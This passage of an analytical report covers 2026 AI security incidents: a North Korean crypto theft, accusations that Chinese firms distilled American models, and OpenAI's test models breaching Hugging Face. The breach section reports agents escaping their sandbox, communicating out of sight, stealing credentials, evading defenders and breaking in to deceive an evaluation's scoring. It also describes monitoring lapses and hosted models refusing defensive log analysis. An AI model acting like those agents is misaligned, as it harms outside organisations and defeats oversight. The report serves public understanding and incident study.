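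The laundering that followed is better documented. The analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation under human supervision was a more likely explanation for that speed than an AI agent.

The two cases therefore differ in whose AI the hackers used and who could observe it. Anthropic observed the attackers using Claude and may have overestimated the model's importance. In its account, Binance mentions only its own AI, and investigators could not similarly observe any model the hackers may have used elsewhere.

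### Frozen money and a call for sanctions

American agencies concentrated on recovering the money. The FBI, the Secret Service and IRS criminal investigators asked cryptocurrency companies to block transactions from the listed addresses. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from trading. Others froze funds, some within minutes of the theft.

By 12 November the Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). On 23 November the department began proceedings to take permanent control of more than $1.1 billion. Its announcement, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), said the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return a total of over $2.9 billion, a little under half of what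 the hackers took. The official announcements gave much of the credit to cooperation between the government and private companies.

In a separate action announced the same week as the court orders, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted computer infrastructure that North Korean hackers had used for fake video meetings, some with AI-generated imitations of well-known people in the industry. The scheme had brought in more than $400 million in 18 months. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the hackers had also used it against Binance.

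On 7 November, a State Department spokesperson said that, particularly after the Binance theft, it was "critical for governments to work together" against North Korea's hacking and the income it brings (The Korea Times, *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats*, 2026). The spokesperson asked all United Nations members to enforce existing sanctions and recommended that countries coordinate further sanctions of their own.

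South Korea, an obvious partner, had not decided how to respond. Its foreign ministry was reviewing possible measures, including cyber sanctions. An official at its unification ministry said that talks on sanctions had not begun because the facts of the theft were not yet fully established. Seoul evidently did not consider the FBI's attribution sufficient by itself. The State Department did not say whether it had shared its findings with South Korea.

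The United States imposed new sanctions on North Korean targets that autumn, the day before the theft. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* lists ten individuals and one organisation involved in schemes to place North Korean IT workers in American companies. Australia and the European Union also imposed sanctions related to North Korea in October, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026). None of these sanctions can have been a response to the Binance theft, and no sanctions over the theft appear to have followed by early December.

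Sanctions on North Korea may also miss the people who now have the money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If he is right, the Chinese police would be the most useful partner, but the United States would find their help much harder to get than South Korea's.

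### Why officials asked for help with money and not with AI

The Binance theft seems to have prompted few calls for cooperation on AI, at least from American officials. Their requests concerned stolen funds and North Korea's weapons programmes, and the State Department's published remarks did not mention AI.

Officials may not have mentioned the hijacked tool because they didn't yet know about it. That would explain its absence from the FBI's request of 31 October, three days before Binance published its account, but not from the State Department's remarks four days after publication. Still, the department's spokesperson was answering a reporter's question about sanctions, so the omission is weak evidence of what the department thought of AI.

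Zhao, Schiffer and several journalists had already connected the theft with AI, so officials who wanted to use it to argue for AI cooperation could have quoted them.

It seems more likely that officials had a more urgent request, which was for exchanges to freeze the stolen money while it was still within their reach, as it was moving from wallet to wallet. An agreement on AI would not have recovered any of the $6.3 billion. The United States also already had sanctions against North Korea and long experience of tracing its thefts.

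Binance could also address the weakness the hackers exploited by restricting what its internal AI tools could reach, which required no help from other countries. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, an early article on the company's findings, reported plans for more spending on AI-based detection and a fund for security research, neither of which depended on other countries. Anthropic's problem, by contrast, extended to other developers, since the hackers it had banned could become their customers.

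Who described each attack to the public probably mattered too. An AI developer discovered the Claude campaign and presented it as a turning point for AI and cybersecurity. Police and sanctions officials handled the Binance case from the start. They had been pursuing North Korean cryptocurrency thieves for years and treated this theft as the largest in a long series.

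## The dispute over distillation of American models by Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using false accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The companies allegedly wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, whereas the hackers of the previous year had used Claude to attack other organisations. By September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the models of several American developers in this way. China replied that training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, is normal in the industry. That is true, so the dispute is about how the companies obtained the answers, how much they gained, and whether countries other than the United States have reason to care.

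### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the "teacher", to train a weaker one, the "student". The developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions or tasks and discards the poor answers. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until its output resembles the teacher's. The student never receives the teacher's weights. It learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of task in the set and may remain weak at others.

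Distillation can use a small set of training examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

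In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A strong teacher model can also set these tasks and score the attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and also gave it finished answers and asked it to write out the step-by-step reasoning that might have produced them. This reasoning is valuable for training because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

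Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic acknowledged, and nobody in the dispute objects to that.

### False accounts and resold access

SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, judges distillation mainly by whether it is authorised. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026, objects to companies that use deception or evade access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

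Chinese developers get around these rules through resellers, which American agencies call "transfer stations". A reseller opens many accounts under false details, some directly with the AI company and some through cloud providers, and spreads its customers' requests across them. When the AI company closes one account, the reseller opens another. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. SCSP cautions that using a reseller doesn't prove distillation. Some customers presumably just want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

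### What 670 exchanges per account means for detection

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) in the three campaigns. MiniMax was responsible for most of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for only about 1 percent.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Anthropic's stated grounds for attribution |
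|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers on censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, agents that operate a computer | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

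The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account across 24,000 accounts, which is not suspicious. A programmer who uses Claude all day could probably reach that total within a few weeks. A usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped many honest customers.

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but it gave dates in a later accusation. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that, in a letter of 10 June to two US senators, Anthropic linked almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators connected with Alibaba. That averages roughly 26 exchanges per account per day.

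Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, at least five times the overall average. Even so, Anthropic found the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation because the accounts were of different types.

A developer therefore has to look for what many accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also looks for tens of thousands of similar requests that target the same narrow skill. But if a company spreads its requests over Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, each developer sees only part of the pattern. This is the best technical argument for sharing information among competitors.

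Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying data, as it had with the 2025 hacking campaign, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. But this time Anthropic named the companies, and its competitors made similar complaints the same month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and used disguised routes to evade its restrictions. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. All three companies have a commercial interest in making the accusation, but each could observe the traffic on its own systems.

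In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of running distillation attacks on Claude. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges, and the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.

### Competitors begin to share information

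On 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a national security research institute in Washington, called this a strong first step but predicted that antitrust law would hinder the sharing.

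Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another, because they could use the information to fix prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law unless companies shared information that revealed business details or could affect prices. Under that opinion, companies can easily share a list of malicious network addresses, but evidence of distillation is harder to share because it consists largely of records of what customers bought and how they used it. FDD recommended that the two agencies issue a new opinion and that Congress amend the law on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI companies explicitly.

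In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies could exchange warnings with one another and with the government. But in February 2026 a senior official said there was no timeline for setting it up.

Some experts worried that companies and officials would focus too narrowly on distillation. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Chinese companies could also acquire American technology through hacking and insiders. She warned that some defences against distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from defending against other threats. She favoured measures that help against several threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models.

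### From a White House memo to the September advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. His memo promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Lawfare's commentators welcomed the speed of the response but were "underwhelmed" by these measures. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

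In a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the State Department asked American diplomats around the world to raise concerns about distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

The administration was more hesitant about penalties. Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba in June, but Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. That month, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of government departments had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign firms. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

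In July the White House singled out Moonshot in its accusations. American and Chinese officials also discussed distillation that month at a meeting in Chengdu. The Americans warned that collecting model output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against genuine theft but made no concrete commitment.

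The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which American models several of them had used and for what. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it.

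They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, compare observations and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. If a developer wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer unknowingly pays for worse answers.

Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out until the second half of 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates of both models, but their dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot had no access restriction to evade. These mistakes don't make the main accusation false, but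 they make the details harder to trust, and the agencies published little of the evidence behind them.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused the United States of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

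Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which weakens that comparison. An American company can often download one and train on its output without a false account, though the model's licence determines whether it may do so. The reply defended distillation in general but, at least as Chen and Li reported it, did not address the fraudulent accounts or the resellers.

By mid-October, the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Most of the practical response came from developers. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a technique that can help extract a model's reasoning.

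### Theft or a broken contract

American officials and companies often call distillation theft, but it is not clearly theft under American law. A company that distils Claude against Anthropic's terms has broken a contract. A Just Security article that argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies concedes that it is an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Anthropic sells Claude's outputs to anyone it accepts as a customer, so it is hard to call them secret. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen advised Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms, which suggests that existing law does not plainly cover it.

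The false accounts give prosecutors a better case. According to Just Security, the American law against unauthorised access to computers may fit more directly, because the companies used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. If Anthropic is right about the stolen credit cards, whoever used them committed an ordinary crime, whether or not distillation itself is illegal. A charge would still be hard to enforce against people in China.

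The accusation is awkward for American developers, who trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing without asking. In February, Fortune (2026) covered the argument over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the Chinese companies deliberately evaded access controls. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because Just Security itself allows that American developers may have violated the terms of the websites they copied. Neither side's conduct excuses the other's, but the comparison makes it harder for American companies to ask foreign governments for sympathy.

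The distinction also matters for diplomacy, because the 2015 US–China agreement banned theft through hacking, while a company distilling a model usually sends it questions and pays for the answers.

### How much the copies gain

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side had an incentive to make its claim, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much distillation contributed.

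The timing only partly supports the American view. SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of AI models. It estimated that the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before the distillation they documented. But there may have been earlier campaigns. Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. The lead might also have grown faster after January 2025 without distillation. SCSP warns that the narrowing alone doesn't establish its cause.

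The number of exchanges is also a poor measure. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges with Claude, compared with MiniMax's 13 million, but it allegedly used several other companies' models too. The Shanghai researchers also considered 5,000 well-chosen answers enough to be worth training on. A small set of answers can improve a specific skill, but it will not turn a weak model into a frontier model.

The effects of making distillation harder may provide better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to more effective safeguards against distillation. This suggests that Z.AI depended to some degree on the output of American models, although the evidence comes from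 a single anonymous source. In the same week, Z.AI released another model and credited a new design for performance that matched models about three times its size.

American officials have not been consistent about the benefits of distillation. In April, Kratsios wrote that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' reliability, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the agencies described distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. Both claims could be true if distilled models do well on tests and fail at unfamiliar work, but neither Kratsios nor the agencies offered evidence of that.

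Anthropic has long supported American export controls on chips, and it also argues that Chinese progress does not show that they have failed. It says much of that progress came from American models, and that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. The argument is coherent, but it depends on distillation having contributed a lot to Chinese progress, which Anthropic asserted without measuring.

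### Lost safeguards as a reason for other countries to care

A contract dispute between companies gives a foreign government little reason to act, so Anthropic emphasised security. It argued that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a Chinese company then publishes its model's weights, the dangerous abilities become available everywhere.

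Distillation could plausibly transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, because a student model trained only on Claude's answers to programming tasks learns to program but gets few examples of Claude refusing anything. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training while leaving substantial abilities in place. But a developer can add its own safeguards, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, whether or not it was distilled. The important question for other countries is whether distillation makes dangerous models available sooner than they would otherwise have been. The security argument therefore depends on the same unanswered question of how much the student gains from distillation.

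Military use is a more specific concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters report, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It found that military researchers had themselves trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. SCSP also found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Chinese military use would worry Japan or Australia more than a country that has no quarrel with China, whereas an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon would endanger every country, including China.

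Many countries also benefit from cheap Chinese models. According to figures Chen and Li cite from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, four of the five most used models in early September were Chinese. Nearly 200 American start-ups had asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. If a government joined the campaign against distillation, its own companies might have to pay more for AI.

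### An American front without allies

The three agencies wrote that distillation called for a coordinated response from the US government, private industry and "allied nations", but only American agencies signed the advisory. In August 2025, the same three agencies had published a warning about Chinese state hackers together with international partners, according to CISA. That warning concerned intrusions into networks around the world, so the partners had victims of their own, while the distillation advisory listed only American victims.

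No allied government appears to have joined the accusation or publicly adopted measures against distillation at America's request by early December 2026, though some may be sharing information privately. Allies would have had to rely on evidence held by American companies and agencies, and the United States had itself postponed penalties to protect its relations with China.

American policy may have made allies warier, since countries have less reason to help protect American models if they cannot count on access to them. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that the United States had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The report also described fears in the British government after Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release.

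Washington has meanwhile used chip licensing, which does not require its allies' agreement. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November introduced licence requirements meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The rule makes it harder to train a large model on another model's outputs, but it does not prevent distillation.

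An agreement with China seems possible only on narrower terms. Its officials will not accept that distillation is theft, but they said in Chengdu that they were open to acting against the theft of intellectual property. It would be easier to start with stolen credit cards and access keys, since neither government claims that using them is normal industry practice.

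## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, unlike in the attacks that American companies and agencies blamed on China and North Korea. Hugging Face spent about a week investigating the breach without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it did not know during that week that its own models were behind it.

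### What Hugging Face holds

Developers publish open-weight models and datasets on Hugging Face for others to download. Customers also keep private datasets on the platform and run small applications, called Spaces, on its servers. A hacker who altered a popular model or software package could reach everyone who later downloaded it, so a breach of Hugging Face could spread much further than a breach of an ordinary company.

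The platform is also hard to defend. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a commentary in which Martin Alderson pointed to the platform's many interfaces for running untrusted models and code. Hugging Face runs strangers' programs as part of its service, which most companies can refuse to do.

### What the models reached

Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. It was still assessing whether the attacker had reached customers' data.

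Later accounts described a more serious breach. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that its models had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The credentials they collected opened databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging system.

The models also accessed private customer data. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached five customer datasets. According to OpenAI, the models copied some private data into public datasets on the platform, where other users could in principle have found it.

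The finding that public software was untouched remained correct, but the models came closer to changing it than the first disclosure suggested. On 13 July they changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft request to add the change to the main code. The change was never included in a release.

OpenAI found that, besides breaching Hugging Face, its models had used accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a program open to the internet, and the models used it as a base for the main attack. Modal's own platform was unharmed. The models also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging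 Face breach*. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

The models do not seem to have destroyed anything at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said that whenever the models sent a destructive command to its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The harm was mainly exposed data and the work of rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

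### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the models reached Hugging Face's internal systems. In late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet, though the tests allowed neither. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop.

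On 5 July, after an internal service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff shut the service down, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July problem either did not know about the agents' communication or did not grasp its importance. The team that saw it in May and the staff who answered the June alert worked for the same company as those leaders, so no law or trade secret kept them from telling them.

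| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI receives an alert and lets the evaluation continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | 6 before |
| 11–13 July | The models are inside Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, attacker unknown | 5 after |
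| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about activity in its own network | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 after |

Hugging Face may have had warning signs as well. In September, outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had probed the platform weeks before the breach. The agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly structured files to its servers, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). In its August report, OpenAI had already described agents using Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, but said there was no evidence linking this to the July breach.

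### How the two companies found the connection

The intrusion began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected it, and the company had cut off the models' access by Monday. It went public three days later, while it was still working out what the attacker had accessed. It later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

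OpenAI took much longer. The delay was ten days according to the headline of *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026), but nine according to OpenAI's own timeline. If that timeline is accurate, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later, so nearly all of the delay came from not knowing what its models were doing, rather than from knowing and keeping quiet. That is still concerning, because OpenAI was testing how well those models could hack.

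On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the hackers had taken any OpenAI data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network. While investigating, it found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

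Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. The published accounts don't specify when investigators noticed it, but if Hugging Face had been able to circulate such traces among AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its server up to four days sooner. The public disclosure included no such traces. A dedicated channel for warnings between AI companies is supposed to let them share this kind of evidence.

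In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) took more credit than the later timeline supports, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did find activity in OpenAI's own network, but only after Hugging Face had stopped and disclosed the breach, and it needed Hugging Face's answer to link that activity to the breach.

### What an earlier warning could have changed

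OpenAI would probably have prevented the breach if it had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and kept it stopped until it understood what the agents were doing. The short interruption in early July achieved little because staff fixed one weakness and the agents soon found others.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack contains about 17,600 actions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down by day. The models took about 4,900 of them on 9 and 10 July, before they got into Hugging Face's internal systems, so a warning as late as 10 July could still have prevented the breach.

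More than 70 percent of the actions had happened by the end of 11 July, the busiest day, but the remaining 5,000 did much of the damage. The models collected many more credentials on 12 July and downloaded the source code in the first hour of 13 July, so a warning on Saturday evening could have prevented the download.

Such a warning would have had to be specific. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the models rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. OpenAI could have switched the models off, whereas Hugging Face could only block them one path at a time.

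After 13 July, a warning could no longer have limited the damage to Hugging Face, but the company would have known a week sooner who had its data. A warning would also have protected OpenAI, because agents kept attacking its own network until 19 July, when staff began shutting down the evaluation.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses AI to check the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring in hindsight, and staff who received an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, carried on. A new rule addresses that failure more directly, because staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

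### American refusals and a Chinese model

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its log of the attack. It first tried frontier models that run on their developers' servers, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", Forlini reported.

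The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and ran it on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the log never had to leave the company. It estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, so he had an obvious reason to draw that lesson. The written disclosure was more restrained, saying that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. An analyst at a security research centre, who had no open-model platform to promote, gave much the same advice in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

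Hugging Face benefited from being able to run the model itself, and a sufficiently capable open-weight model from another country would have offered the same advantage. Developers of closed models can also approve trustworthy defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach, but a company that applies during an attack may have to wait for approval.

The choice of model looked more awkward in September, when American agencies accused Z.AI and other companies of distilling American models. If the accusation is true, Z.AI's model, which did the work Anthropic's models had refused, may have been trained partly on the output of American models.

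### How new the attack was

On 21 July OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center agreed only in part, saying that the combination of exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws was familiar, but that it was new for AI agents to carry out the whole attack without supervision. The analyst added that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, and warned that such disclosures also serve as "capability marketing".

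Evidence published since then makes the marketing explanation much less convincing. Hugging Face had no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's abilities, and its own records show the attack in detail. OpenAI also gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR counted 1,206 agents that had communicated with one another, and more than 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). By contrast, people still made several important decisions in the 2025 campaign that used Claude.

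The analyst had also cited tests in which the strongest models completed only about 10 to 20 percent of hacking tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest greater ability, since its models had solved 700 of the evaluation's 898 tasks at least once before the breach. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted successes over many attempts.

The point about ordinary weaknesses has better support. The models used passwords and keys left exposed on the internet, and most of their actions failed. They also found several previously unknown flaws, which takes more skill than using a leaked password, but capable human hackers do that too. The ordinary weaknesses make the breach more worrying for other companies, because many of them have the same kinds and will face attackers who can keep trying after thousands of failures.

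The description of the breach as "unprecedented" also became harder to defend as other developers checked their own records. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had found three unrelated cases of similar behaviour by its models. Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Some of these cases may have happened before July. The Hugging Face breach was apparently the largest and the first to become widely known.

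### The "warning shot" and the limits of disclosure

By late August OpenAI was calling the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world, meaning that capable agents without proper safeguards could now get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody had told them to do. The company expected many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

The phrase suits the limited damage but wrongly implies that the breach was the first warning. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running "after the warning signs started flashing". OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also delayed the release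 of its next model, Astra.

Better security may not be enough to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable, according to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, so it is changing both how it trains them and how it confines them.

No law required OpenAI to publish this much detail, as Platformer pointed out, and few companies give outsiders such access to records of their own failure. The outside review by METR and Redwood found that the models already had a way to produce the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could deceive it. This corrected OpenAI's initial statement that the models broke in to get the answers.

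But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). This excluded the 27 June decision to continue, the incomplete repair of 5 July and OpenAI's response after the breach. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI in August, may eventually obtain a fuller account of those decisions.

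## What companies and governments asked for after the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach involved two American companies and no foreign government, and OpenAI could probably have prevented it by stopping its own test. Even so, people in the United States, China and Britain soon cited it in support of very different kinds of cooperation. Hugging Face and the chipmaker Nvidia wanted every defender to have access to open models. Chinese commentators wanted the United States to lower its technological barriers and work with China. Some American lawmakers wanted mandatory testing, while employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow the whole industry down. On 27 August, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter calling for a worldwide effort on cyber defence.

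### Proposals that were ready before the breach

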